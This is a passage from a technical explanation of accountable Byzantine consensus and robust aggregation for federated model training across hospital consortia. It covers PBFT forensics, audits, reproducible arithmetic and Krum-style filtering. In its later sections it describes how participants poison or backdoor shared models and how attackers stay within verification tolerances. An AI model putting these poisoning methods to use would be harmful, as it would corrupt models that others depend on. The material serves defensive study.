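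Sheng and colleagues made this question precise by defining $(m, k, d)$-forensic support. (Here $m$ is not the number of training examples.) Suppose that more than $t$ but at most $m$ replicas are faulty, and that two honest replicas have output conflicting values. The protocol has $(m, k, d)$-forensic support if the messages that $k$ honest replicas received are then enough to prove that at least $d$ particular replicas were Byzantine. The proof has to convince an outsider who assumes nothing about how many replicas are honest.

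They show that PBFT achieves $(2t, 1, t+1)$ if replicas sign every message. With four replicas and $t = 1$, the records of one honest replica are enough to convict two culprits, and these are all the culprits provided that no more than two replicas are faulty. With seven replicas, up to four may be faulty and the proof is sure to expose three, so one may escape. No protocol can guarantee exposing more than $t + 1$ culprits, because that many faulty replicas are enough to split the group.

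The simplest case is a split within a single view, as in the earlier example. Replicas 1, 2 and 3 signed the certificate for 1.96, and replicas 1, 2 and 4 signed the one for 1.75. Anyone who holds both certificates can see that replicas 1 and 2 voted twice and that replicas 3 and 4, which each signed once, did not. Any two certificates share at least $t + 1$ signers, so an investigator can always identify at least $t + 1$ culprits from the two certificates alone.

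### Why view changes are harder

If the two certificates come from different views, comparing their signers can convict the wrong replica.

For example, in the attack across several views described earlier, replicas 1, 2 and 3 commit 1.96 in view 1. After two views without a decision, replica 4 becomes leader, and the faulty replicas 1 and 2 leave 1.96 out of their signed reports to it. Replica 4 therefore proposes 1.75 and attaches those two reports and its own as justification.

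Replica 3, whose report arrived too late, has already voted for 1.96. But PBFT lets a replica change its vote if the new proposal comes with $2t + 1$ reports showing that their senders had not prepared the old value. With at most $t$ faulty replicas, such reports could exist only if no replica had committed 1.96, so changing the vote would be safe. Replica 3 follows the rule and votes for 1.75. Replica 1 stays silent, and the new certificate carries the signatures of replicas 2, 3 and 4.

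| Signed record | Signers |
|---|---|
| Certificate for 1.96, view 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reports attached to the proposal in view 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Certificate for 1.75, view 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

Comparing the first certificate with the reports exposes the cheaters, replicas 1 and 2. Each voted to commit 1.96 and later signed a report that left it out. Proving this takes both messages, because either one alone would look innocent. Comparing the two certificates instead would convict replica 3, which is honest, and miss replica 1, because replicas 2 and 3 signed both.

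In Sheng and colleagues' procedure, a client that sees conflicting results from two views sends all the replicas the earlier certificate's value and both view numbers. Each replica searches its stored proposals for the first one after the earlier decision that led replicas to prepare a different value, and returns it with the attached reports. The client then looks for replicas that signed both the earlier certificate and one of those reports. In some attacks, the reports contain two certificates for different values from the same earlier view, and the client can convict the replicas that signed both certificates.

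It has to be the first such proposal because later ones provide weaker evidence. Once the group has prepared 1.75, an honest replica will report 1.75 in later view changes, and its report will look much like a culprit's.

This also explains the limit of $2t$ faulty replicas. Preparing the new value requires votes from $2t + 1$ replicas. If at most $2t$ are faulty, at least one of those voters is honest, and it has kept the proposal and its reports. But $2t + 1$ faulty replicas can prepare the new value among themselves and never show the reports to anyone else. Sheng and colleagues prove that PBFT then can't guarantee that even one culprit will be exposed, whatever the honest replicas have stored.

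### The same protocol without signatures

In their original PBFT paper, Castro and Liskov also described a faster version that replaces most of the signatures with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key it shares with the receiver. The receiver can check that the message came from the other holder of the key, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because it holds the same key and could have made the tag itself.

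The MAC version reaches agreement just as well when at most $t$ replicas are faulty. After a split, though, it offers no forensic support, even if only $t + 1$ replicas are faulty and every honest one hands over its records. Sheng and colleagues prove this by describing two situations that leave the same records. Here are the two situations for a group of four replicas with replica 1 as leader.

In the first situation, replicas 3 and 4 are faulty. Replica 1 honestly proposes 1.96, and replicas 1, 2 and 4 vote for it. Replicas 3 and 4 then use the keys they share with replica 1 to forge a record in which replica 1 proposed 1.75 and all three voted for it.

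In the second situation, replicas 1 and 2 are faulty. Replica 1 proposed 1.75 to replicas 3 and 4, which accepted it. Replicas 1 and 2 then forge a record showing that replica 4 voted with them for 1.96.

In both situations, a hospital receives 1.96 from two replicas and 1.75 from the other two. One pair produces records of votes for 1.96 from replicas 1, 2 and 4, and the other produces records of votes for 1.75 from replicas 1, 3 and 4. The judge sees the same evidence each time, but the guilty pair is different, so any rule that convicts a replica in the first situation will convict an innocent one in the second.

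A consortium that installs PBFT may therefore have very good evidence after a split or none, depending on a detail that makes no difference in normal operation. The evidence from HotStuff, a later voting protocol that reduces the number of messages in a view change, also depends on such a detail. To save traffic, HotStuff's leader attaches only the most recent certificate it knows of to a new proposal, instead of reports from $2t + 1$ replicas. To convict a replica of changing its vote improperly, an investigator must then show which certificate the replica had seen when it voted. Sheng and colleagues compared three versions of HotStuff that differ only in the information a vote includes about that certificate.

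| Protocol | Most faulty replicas allowed ($m$) | Honest records needed ($k$) | Culprits exposed ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT, all messages signed | $2t$ | 1 | $t + 1$ |
| HotStuff, vote includes the certificate's view number | $2t$ | 1 | $t + 1$ |
| HotStuff, vote includes the certificate's hash | $2t$ | $t + 1$ | $t + 1$ |
| HotStuff, vote includes neither | $t + 1$ | $2t$ | 1 |
| PBFT with MACs | $t + 1$ | $2t$ | 0 |

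Adding one number to each vote thus makes the difference between exposing one culprit and exposing $t + 1$.

Some protocols need only $2t + 1$ replicas, because they assume that messages always arrive within a known time. That makes them attractive to small consortia, but Sheng and colleagues prove that none of them can guarantee exposing more than one culprit. With three replicas, suppose the middle one agrees on 1.96 with the first and on 1.75 with the third. The middle replica is guilty, but one of the other two may have helped it by falsely reporting that the other's messages never arrived, and nobody can tell from the records which one did.

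### How cheap accountability can be

Before this work, Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli had argued in *Polygraph* (2019) that PBFT was not accountable and that making it so would require significant changes or overhead. Their Polygraph protocol is accountable, but its communication grows with the fourth power of the number of replicas. Doubling the group therefore multiplies traffic by about sixteen, compared with about four in PBFT's ordinary voting phases, where every replica sends messages to every other.

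Sheng and colleagues reply that this definition of accountability is too narrow, because it requires the two replicas that disagree to be able to identify the culprits by themselves. Their own definition lets an investigator ask the other replicas for records. Under their definition, signed PBFT needs hardly any extra communication, because the replicas only have to send the proof to the client after a split. The replicas do have to use signatures that keep the list of signers instead of threshold signatures, which merge many signatures into one without showing who contributed.

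Both sides can be right because they use different definitions. In the view-change example, replica 3 could hold the certificate for 1.96 but lack the reports proving that replicas 1 and 2 cheated, if it was offline when replica 4 sent them out. This is a failure under the Polygraph definition, but under the other definition replica 3 can ask replica 4 for the reports. The second definition is probably good enough for a consortium of hospitals, because its members know each other and a contract can oblige them to keep records for an investigation. The Polygraph definition is more useful when a replica must react to a split immediately or when the other replicas may be unreachable.

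In *As Easy as ABC* (2022), Civit, Gilbert and others found a way to get the stronger property with much less overhead. Their method, ABC, works with any voting protocol without changing its inner workings. Before acting on the protocol's result, a replica sends the others a signed confirmation of it and waits for $2t + 1$ matching confirmations. An honest replica confirms only one result for each decision, regardless of the view.

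In the example, replica 3 would have confirmed 1.96 for round 12 and would refuse to confirm 1.75 later. Both values can take effect only if at least $t + 1$ replicas confirm both. An investigator can compare the two sets of confirmations, as with a split inside one view, and no longer needs the view-change reports. When at most $t$ replicas are faulty, all the honest ones get the same result and can supply the $2t + 1$ confirmations themselves, so the extra step doesn't block any decisions. It adds messages and some delay to every decision, including the great majority where nobody cheats.

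### When every replica may be dishonest

So far, the replicas themselves have held most of the evidence. If nearly all of them are dishonest, they can discard it and write a new history with valid signatures. Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues (2022), in *IA-CCF*, address this by giving clients evidence to keep. IA-CCF is a prototype that extends Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a system for running permissioned ledgers. They note that two packages for permissioned blockchains, Hyperledger Besu and Quorum, use variants of PBFT that don't retain proof of what each replica did, and so can't assign blame.

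IA-CCF's voting protocol is a modified PBFT in which the leader carries out a batch of requests before proposing it. The leader's signed proposal contains two Merkle roots, one covering the batch's requests and results and the other covering the ledger so far. The other replicas carry out the same requests and sign only if they get the same roots. Each signature thus commits a replica to the new results and to the whole history before them.

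PBFT normally needs a second signature from each replica in the commit phase, but IA-CCF avoids this. Each replica picks a secret random number for the batch and puts the number's hash in the message it signs in the first phase. Once it has prepared the batch, it reveals the number. Anyone can check that the number matches the signed hash, so revealing it serves as a signed commit message. The leader later writes these signatures and numbers into the ledger, in an order that all the replicas follow, so that honest replicas' copies stay identical.

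The client gets a receipt recording which request ran, at what position in the ledger, and with what result. The receipt includes signatures from $2t + 1$ replicas and the Merkle path that links the result to what they signed. With four replicas, a receipt takes up 623 bytes, so a hospital can easily keep one for every round of training.

An audit starts when someone holds receipts that can't all be true. Anyone can act as the auditor, who proceeds in four steps.

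1. The auditor checks the signatures on the receipts.
2. The auditor obtains the relevant stretch of the ledger, along with a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the system's state from before the disputed requests.
3. The auditor checks that the ledger is well formed and that each receipt matches the entry at its position.
4. If everything matches, the auditor starts from the checkpoint and runs the requests again to see whether the recorded results are correct.

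Shamis and colleagues tested this with a banking benchmark, but the same steps would apply to training. Suppose all four replicas conspire in round 12. They give hospital A a receipt for an average of 1.75, signed by replicas 1, 2 and 3, although the recorded updates are 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1. Hospital A later learns from hospitals B and C what updates they sent and asks for an audit.

The conspirators can't alter A's receipt, because A has it. If they leave 1.75 in the ledger, the replay gives 1.96, and the auditor can blame every replica that signed the entry. If they change the ledger to show 1.96, the new entry needs three signatures too, and at least two of the signers must also have signed the receipt. If they attribute the difference to a view change, the ledger must include three replicas' view-change reports, all omitting the batch in the receipt, and at least two of those replicas must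 also have signed the receipt.

In every case the audit exposes at least $t + 1$ replicas, more than a third of the group, even if all the replicas are dishonest. The result is a file that anyone can check, unlike the scores in iPBFT. If fewer than $2t + 1$ replicas misbehaved, the file can be checked without rerunning the requests.

In a training consortium, the auditor replays only the server's work, averaging the recorded updates again without repeating the hospitals' local training. The replay therefore can't show whether the hospitals computed their updates honestly. Someone must also store the updates for at least the period that audits may cover. At four bytes per weight, one update for McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network takes about 6.7 megabytes, so 100 rounds with ten participants would take about 6.7 gigabytes. A large language model would need thousands of times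 more storage.

### The enforcer, and the problem of silence

The conspirators can also refuse to hand over the ledger. IA-CCF therefore relies on an outside enforcer, such as a court or an arbitrator. The members sign a contract that sets penalties for misbehaviour and for failing to produce the ledger by a deadline. The enforcer first requests the ledger from the replicas that signed the latest receipt, which should respond within minutes. If they don't, it asks the organisations that run them, which may have days to respond. It penalises the organisations if they still don't produce the ledger.

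This brings back a trusted party, though one with less to do than a central server. The enforcer takes no part in the training and acts only when there is a dispute. In the worst case, it has to repeat the requests between two consecutive checkpoints. To discourage frivolous cases, it can also punish an auditor who submits an incorrect proof. But it could do harm by refusing to act or by punishing members without valid evidence, and Shamis and colleagues assume that it won't. They also admit that a very slow honest member could miss the deadline and be punished, but they expect deadlines to be long enough to make this unlikely.

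A signature also shows which key was used, but not who used it or why. If an intruder takes over hospital B's replica and signs two histories with it, the proof against B looks the same as if B's managers had ordered the fraud. Shamis and colleagues accept this and hold the member responsible for its replica, which gives the member a reason to protect the machine. Members of a training consortium, especially small clinics with no security staff, should understand this responsibility before they sign the contract.

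Somebody also has to notice the cheating. Hospital A's receipt for 1.75 is valid by itself, so A would have no reason to ask for an audit unless it compared receipts with the others or routinely checked the ledger. Receipts make cheating provable, but the consortium still has to decide who checks them and how often.

The largest gap concerns replicas that do nothing, since a missing message might be due to a malicious replica, a broken cable or a client that never sent anything. IA-CCF doesn't blame a replica for failing to answer or withholding a receipt, and Sheng and colleagues cover only cases where honest replicas reach conflicting results. They observe that attacks that only stall a system don't provide undeniable evidence of guilt, and suggest that proofs of such attacks may have to be weaker or involve an outside party that everyone trusts.

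In training, the easiest way for a lead server to cheat is to ignore a hospital's update, because the hospital then has no receipt to show a judge. Shamis and colleagues suggest that such a client could send its request to the enforcer, which would pass it on and check whether the replicas return a receipt before a deadline. They leave the details for future work.

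## Agreeing on the inputs and reproducing the calculation

Replicas that recompute an aggregate check it only against the updates they receive, so they will approve 1.75 if the leader leaves out hospital C's update. In Yang and colleagues' design, the replicas have no other source of updates because participants send them only to the leader. A leader could omit updates selectively, for example by dropping only those that would weaken a backdoor.

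### Sending every update to every replica

One remedy is to stop using the leader as the collector. *SPDL* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system without separate servers, in which every node trains the model and keeps the ledger. Before training starts, the nodes elect a leader by a lottery whose result everyone can check. Each round then has four steps.

1. Every node computes a gradient, adds noise for privacy, and sends the result to all the others.
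2. The leader applies Krum, a rule that picks the one gradient lying closest to its neighbours, and proposes it in a block.
3. Every other node applies Krum to the gradients it received itself. It votes for the block if its own result lies within a margin $\delta$ of the leader's.
4. After PBFT's usual prepare and commit votes, all the nodes add the block and use the leader's gradient to change their models.

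If the round takes too long, the nodes send view-change messages, and $2t + 1$ of these allow them to abandon it.

The leader can no longer drop C's gradient unnoticed, but honest replicas may now hold different sets of gradients. A replica that receives nothing from C counts C's gradient as zero. In the hospital example the gradients were 4, 2 and −1. With plain weighted averaging in place of Krum, a replica that has all three gets 0.4, and a replica that missed C's gets 1.0. If an honest leader proposes 0.4, the proposal doesn't match the second replica's result, so the leader appears dishonest. If two of the four replicas missed C's gradient, the block can't get the three votes it needs.

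C can also cause this on purpose by sending its gradient to only half of the nodes. Xu and colleagues assume that training proceeds in synchronous rounds, which deals with slow links but not with this trick. They also ran all their nodes on a single server, so their experiments provide little evidence about lost messages. The margin $\delta$, for which they give no value, doesn't solve the problem either, because it would have to be at least 0.6 here, which is larger than the correct answer.

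### Fixing the list before the sum

The group is safer if it votes twice, first on which updates count and then on the aggregate. The first vote puts a list of hashes on the ledger, and every replica works from that list. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) outlines a system of this kind but does not build it. Participants upload their updates to shared storage and register an identifier for each file on the ledger. Committee members then use these identifiers to fetch the files and combine them. The aggregation rule is also on the ledger, and any change to it must wait at least five rounds, so nobody can choose a convenient rule after seeing the updates.

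A dishonest leader could still try to keep C's hash off the list. PBFT limits this if C sends its registration to all the replicas, because they will replace a leader that doesn't process it in time. At most $t$ faulty leaders can serve in a row, so the hash gets on the list as long as registration stays open for $t + 1$ leaders.

Signed receipts protect C better. C sends its update to all the replicas and asks each one to sign a receipt for it. If C collects $2t + 1$ receipts, at least $t + 1$ come from honest replicas. These refuse to approve any list without C's hash, which leaves only $2t$ replicas, one too few to approve it. With four replicas, three receipts therefore guarantee C a place on the list. The honest replicas should also pass the update on to the leader, which may not have received it. An honest replica signs for only one update per participant and round, so a dishonest C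 can't collect $2t + 1$ receipts for each of two different updates. But C can't prove that a replica refused to sign, and receipts are useful only if C gets them before the list closes.

The group needs a rule for when to stop accepting uploads. *BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) avoids deadlines by making the aggregation program wait until every participant has uploaded. This prevents a leader from leaving anyone out, but it also lets one hospital halt training for everyone, either because its connection fails or because it deliberately withholds its upload.

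A deadline avoids that, but replicas may disagree about which updates met it, since an update may reach one replica just before midnight and another just after. The replicas can settle this by voting on a closing entry, so that only hashes before it on the ledger count. Honest replicas should reject a closing entry that arrives before the deadline on their own clocks, or the leader could close the list as soon as the participants it favors had registered. Even a fair deadline shuts out slow participants. If C's link is always too slow, the hospitals get 1.75 every round, and an attacker who can slow C's link can cause the same result without controlling any replica.

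The group can discard late updates or carry them over. *LiteChain* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) carries over late models from groups of devices and scales their weight in proportion to $1/\sqrt{a+1}$, where $a$ is the model's age in time steps. A model three steps old therefore counts half as much as a fresh one. This wastes less work than discarding late models, but a leader who can delay C's update by three steps can halve C's influence.

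The list may also include a hash whose file is missing from most or all replicas, because C never uploaded the file or sent it to only a few. The replicas must either agree to remove such entries or accept an entry only after enough of them have signed that they hold its file.

### Same inputs, different answers

Once the list is fixed, every replica must run the same calculation on it. Making sure they all use the same software version is the easier part. *A Framework for Verifiable and Auditable Federated Anomaly Detection* (Santin, Skarbovsky and colleagues, 2022) puts a hash of the whole program package on the ledger, and each node checks its copy against the hash before running it. But the same program can give different results on different machines.

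The main cause is rounding. Computers usually keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The same problem occurs with more digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001 when added from left to right and 0.6 when added from right to left. Such a small difference does no harm to a model, but the two results have completely different hashes, so a replica that compares hashes would reject an honest leader.

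In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain why the order of additions and the rounding vary between machines. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of units and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip. Some machines compute $a \times b + c$ in one step and round once, while others also round after the multiplication. A weighted average consists of such steps. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, whereas ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that Tensor Cores, Nvidia's special units for multiplying matrices, handle partial sums differently depending on the implementation.

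Many machine-learning packages have a "deterministic mode", but this only makes one machine repeat its own results. According to *EigenAI* (2026), such settings also cover only some operations, and replicas must use GPUs of the same architecture to get matching results. Requiring the same architecture is poorly suited to PBFT, which relies on replicas failing independently.

With plain averaging the differences stay tiny, but rules that select updates can magnify them. Suppose four hospitals send 1.6, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3, and one of them may be Byzantine. Krum, as Xu and colleagues define it, here scores each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbour, which in exact arithmetic is 0.2 for all four. A computer can't store any of the four numbers exactly, so rounding breaks the tie. In 32-bit arithmetic 1.6 and 1.8 are very slightly closer together, while in 64-bit arithmetic 2.1 and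 2.3 are. If ties within a pair go to the smaller number, the 32-bit replica outputs 1.6 and the 64-bit replica outputs 2.1, so a difference in the eighth digit becomes a difference of 0.5.

### How much room a tolerance leaves

The simplest response is for each node to accept any result close enough to its own, as SPDL does. All the nodes then adopt the leader's number, so they hold the same value. But an honest leader needs only a very small tolerance. For the three-hospital average in 32-bit arithmetic, two correct replicas should differ by less than a millionth.

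If the margin is 0.01 instead, a dishonest leader can report 1.97 in place of 1.96 and still receive every vote. A leader that remains leader for 100 rounds and always shifts the weight in the same direction could move it by up to 1.0, though training on honest data would counteract changes that raise the error. It can also choose the direction separately for each weight in the model, which gives it far more influence than a 0.01 change to a single weight would. No replica sees a result outside the margin, so nobody has grounds to accuse the leader.

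*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking neural networks that someone else runs, and tests how much an attacker can achieve within the system's tolerances. The system sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, based on either the mathematical worst case for rounding error or the measured differences between honest results on several GPU models. For language models of the usual design, the measured tolerances are 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, succeeded when the system used only the worst-case tolerances, and none succeeded against the measured ones. In a dispute, the parties narrow their disagreement down to a single operation, which a small committee can then judge against the measured tolerances, provided that most of the committee is honest.

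These results are encouraging, but they concern models that have already been trained. During training, each round starts from the previous round's result, so errors within the limits can build up.

With Krum, the margin on the output would have to be 0.5 in the example above, which is too large to be useful. The leader could instead name the update it selected, and the replicas could check that that update's score is within a tiny margin of the best. The leader could then choose only among updates that hospitals had really sent and whose scores were nearly tied for the best. A colluding participant might still create such a tie deliberately.

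### Exact arithmetic and what it costs

Integers avoid the problem, because their sum is the same in any order. Each hospital multiplies its weight by a million and rounds once, before signing. The replicas then compute

$$100 \times 1{,}600{,}000 + 300 \times 1{,}800{,}000 + 600 \times 2{,}100{,}000 = 1{,}960{,}000{,}000$$

and divide by the 1,000 scans to get 1,960,000, which stands for 1.96. This is called fixed-point arithmetic. The group must agree on the scale, on how to round the division, and on a size of integer that won't overflow. The sum above is already close to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, so 64 bits would be safer. The same method makes Krum's four-way tie exact, and a fixed rule, such as taking the first update on the list, can break it. Krum adds up squared differences over all the weights, though, so it may need even larger integers.

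The alternative is to keep ordinary floating-point numbers and make every machine handle them the same way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps, which fixes the order of additions wherever the order matters and runs everything else in parallel. Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to several kinds of hardware and trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 48 GPUs. Anyone can rerun a single step of that training on one ordinary machine and compare the result bit for bit.

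Arun and colleagues also discuss an earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, which calculates with extra digits and records how it rounded the doubtful cases so that a checker can round them the same way. This takes less computing time, but it produces 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it fails if an error extends beyond the extra digits. The table shows how these methods affect running time.

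| Method | Test | Running time (ordinary software = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| RepOps, Arun and colleagues | Training Llama-1B on an A100 GPU | 1.67 |
| RepOps, Arun and colleagues | Training Llama-1B on an older T4 GPU | 4.74 |
| RepOps, Arun and colleagues | Training the smaller DistilBERT on an A100 | 4.12 |
| Recorded rounding | Training GPT-2 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Extended RepOps, Donaghy and colleagues | Training Open-1B on 48 H100 GPUs | 5.2 |
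| Measured and worst-case tolerances, Yao and colleagues | Running Qwen3-8B | 1.003 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Arun and colleagues measured against ordinary 32-bit software, whereas Donaghy and colleagues measured against heavily optimised 16-bit software, a harder standard. The figure of 5.2 also leaves out the time they spent hashing the model's state after every step, about 6 seconds each time, which cut the training speed by a further 22%. To save time, they trained with 8-bit integers in much of the network, and the model ended with a somewhat higher error than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

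Most consortia can avoid this overhead, because it comes from repeating the training, and replicas usually repeat only the aggregation. Averaging ten updates for a network with 1.66 million weights takes about 17 million multiplications and additions, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Fixed-point arithmetic seems the better choice for aggregation. Reproducible operators become worthwhile when replicas rerun a participant's training or vote on a model's measured accuracy, since in such a vote a borderline model could pass on one machine and fail on another.

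### Files on the chain or only their hashes

An auditor who wants to repeat the calculation needs the updates themselves. Storing them in the blocks, as Yang and colleagues do, gives every replica a copy but makes the ledger grow quickly. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using Hyperledger Fabric to record training by 50 devices.

| What the ledger stores | After 1 round | After 100 rounds |
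|---|---|---|
| The full model | 147.2 MB | 14.4 GB |
| The model's hash | 96.7 KB | 9.4 MB |
| The hash, with LiteChain's smaller committee and periodic deletion | 29.6 KB | 0.58 MB |

The 26.3-megabyte model file takes up more than five times as much space on the chain because the software splits it across several blocks, each with its own signatures. The space used on the chain barely changes between 50 and 300 devices, so it appears to cover one model per round. Storing every device's update would take many times more space.

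A hash saves this space, but nobody can rebuild a file from it. If the ledger holds only the hash of C's update and the file is lost, the auditor can't recalculate the average or prove that 1.75 is false. The hash also doesn't show who lost the file. Onobhayedo and Oamen ask for at least two copies in different places. In a consortium, $t + 1$ replicas could each sign that they have stored the file, which ensures that at least one honest replica has a copy.

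BlockFLA was an early attempt to combine the two approaches. Participants send their full updates to a private Hyperledger Fabric chain, where a program averages them. They also post the SHA-256 hash of each update on Ethereum, a public chain. If members of the private chain later changed an update, it would no longer match its public hash. Posting a hash took 35 to 75 seconds on an Ethereum test network, regardless of model size.

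The scheme is meant to punish participants who plant backdoors, even if the others discover the backdoors only after training. Every participant pays a deposit. When one participant accuses another, the private chain recomputes the hash of the suspect's stored update. If it doesn't match the public hash, the suspect loses the deposit. If the hashes match, the accuser may download the suspect's updates and look for the backdoor, but loses its own deposit if it finds nothing.

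A mismatch shows that two files differ, but not who changed one of them. In Desai and colleagues' implementation, one organisation controls the private chain. If that organisation altered C's stored update, C could lose its deposit. Checking the signature on C's original upload would show who was at fault, but the procedure they describe compares only hashes.

The search for the backdoor requires the complete updates. The investigator replays the training, finds the weights that matter most to the backdoor, and ranks participants by how much they changed those weights. The ranking identified the attackers perfectly in three of four tests. In the fourth, with 100 participants, ten attackers and unevenly distributed data, only four of the ten highest-ranked participants were attackers, so fining all ten would have punished six innocent participants.

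LiteChain keeps much less. It divides devices into clusters, each with one committee member that collects the devices' models. This member discards models that do no better than guessing, averages the rest, and proposes a block containing the hash of the average. It also sends the average to the other committee members. They check the signature, confirm that the hash is new, test the averaged model's accuracy, and vote much as in PBFT.

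As with FL-PBFT, the accuracy test replaces recomputing the average, so a false average can pass. The threshold is again the accuracy of random guessing, 10% on the ten-class image set used in the experiments. The hash then proves only that everyone received the same model.

LiteChain also deletes old records (every 20 rounds in the experiments), which explains much of its small size after 100 rounds. If someone discovered a backdoor months later, as in the cases BlockFLA's deposits are meant to cover, an investigator would no longer have even the hashes from the relevant rounds.

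## Filtering harmful updates from participants

The safeguards described so far control the servers but not the participants. If hospital C deliberately mislabels its scans and trains on them, all four replicas can approve the resulting average without breaking any rules.

Machines that vote on an update can't check that its sender computed it correctly from real data, a general problem described in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017). They could all train on the same agreed data, but then each would do the whole job, which defeats the purpose of distributing it, and the hospitals would have to hand over their scans. The defence therefore has to be in the aggregation rule that all the replicas run. Krum, the rule proposed in the paper, filters harmful updates but assumes a reliable server. The paper points out that replication can avoid depending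 on a single machine, and PBFT handles that part of the problem.

### Rules that compare the updates

Krum looks for the update with the closest neighbours. Let $K$ participants send updates $u_1, \dots, u_K$, of which up to $b$ are Byzantine. Each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $K - b - 2$ other updates nearest to $u_i$, and the squared distance adds up the squared differences over all the weights in the model. Krum outputs the update with the lowest score. The proof that this works requires $K > 2b + 2$.

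It matters that the score leaves out distant updates. Suppose seven hospitals take part and two are malicious. The five honest ones send 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, which average 1.9, and the attackers send 5.0 and 20.5. A rule that minimised the total squared distance to all the other updates would choose 5.0, because the 20.5 pulls the average of all seven to exactly 5.0. Krum avoids this by counting only the three nearest neighbours when $b = 2$.

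| Update | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.7 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1.9 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 2.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 2.2 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5.0 | 7.84 + 8.41 + 9.61 | 25.86 |
| 20.5 | 240.25 + 334.89 + 338.56 | 913.70 |

Krum outputs 1.9 and discards the updates from the other four honest hospitals. Multi-Krum discards fewer updates by averaging several of the lowest-scoring ones, usually up to $K - b$. Here it would average the five honest updates and also get 1.9.

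Two other common rules treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the participants' values for that weight and takes the middle one, here 2.1. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping two at each end leaves 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, which average 2.07. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) notes that the trimmed mean requires the number of attackers, $b$, as an input. Krum also requires it, but the median doesn't. In practice $b$ is a guess, and a consortium that guesses too low may lose the protection.

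In their basic form, these rules give a hospital with 600 scans no more influence than one with 100. That wastes information, but it also stops an attacker from gaining influence by claiming a million scans.

Many ledger designs build on this family of rules, including those of Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. In Secure Learning Chain, Liang and colleagues use a variant called Mixed Acc-based multi-Krum Aggregation. The name suggests it combines distances with measured accuracy, but they don't explain how in their abstract. *BRFL* (2023) describes a ledger that sorts the updates into clusters, averages each cluster, and tests the averages on the aggregating node's own data.

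### Two limits, for two groups

PBFT tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the replicas, while Krum tolerates a limited number of malicious participants. In Yang and colleagues' test with four replicas and ten participants, PBFT covers one faulty replica and Krum's original proof covers three malicious participants. The two limits are independent, so a fourth malicious participant wouldn't weaken the replicas' vote, and a second faulty replica wouldn't make the participants' updates worse.

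*Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (Zhang, Hua and Qian, 2023) separates the clients, who exchange models directly with their neighbours, from a committee of auditors, who test doubtful models on public data. The blockchain stores the clients' reputations, and at least two thirds of the auditors must sign each change. The paper assumes that attackers control less than a third of the auditors and less than a third of the machines that run the blockchain. It reports good accuracy in tests with 30% malicious clients, but this figure is not a proven bound.

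If the same organisations fill both roles, the group must meet both limits. To tolerate one dishonest member, PBFT needs four members and Krum needs five. To tolerate two, both need seven. PBFT is stricter for three or more; for three, it needs ten members and Krum needs nine. The four-hospital example of Krum in the previous section therefore had one hospital fewer than Krum's proof requires.

### Attacks that stay close to the honest updates

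The value 20.5 is easy to reject. Blanchard and colleagues assume more capable attackers, who can coordinate and who know the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates. In the seven-hospital example, two such attackers could each send 2.2, the highest honest value.

| Rule | Attackers send 5.0 and 20.5 | Attackers both send 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.00 | 1.99 |
| Krum | 1.90 | 2.20 |
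| Multi-Krum, averaging five | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| Median | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 2.07 | 2.07 |

The honest participants' average is 1.90, so plain averaging does best against the quieter attack. Krum does worst because it favours values that are close to others, and three of the values are identical. Robust rules limit how far an attacker can move the result, but within that limit a small push can have more effect than it would under plain averaging. The attackers can also push in the same direction every round.

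Attackers can hide larger changes in a real model, because Krum compares updates by adding up their differences over all the weights. In a network with 1.66 million weights, the ordinary differences in most of them can mask a large change to a few. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) notes that a few abnormal weights can influence Krum. The attacks it develops against Krum also transfer to Bulyan, a later rule built on Krum.

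No aggregation rule can close this gap completely. Formal guarantees usually take the form given in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), where the expected squared error stays below $c\,\delta\rho^2$. Here $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\rho$ measures how much the honest updates differ, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, divide the squared error by the variance of the honest updates and ask how large this ratio can get in the worst case. For every rule it is at least

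$$\frac{b}{K - 2b}.$$

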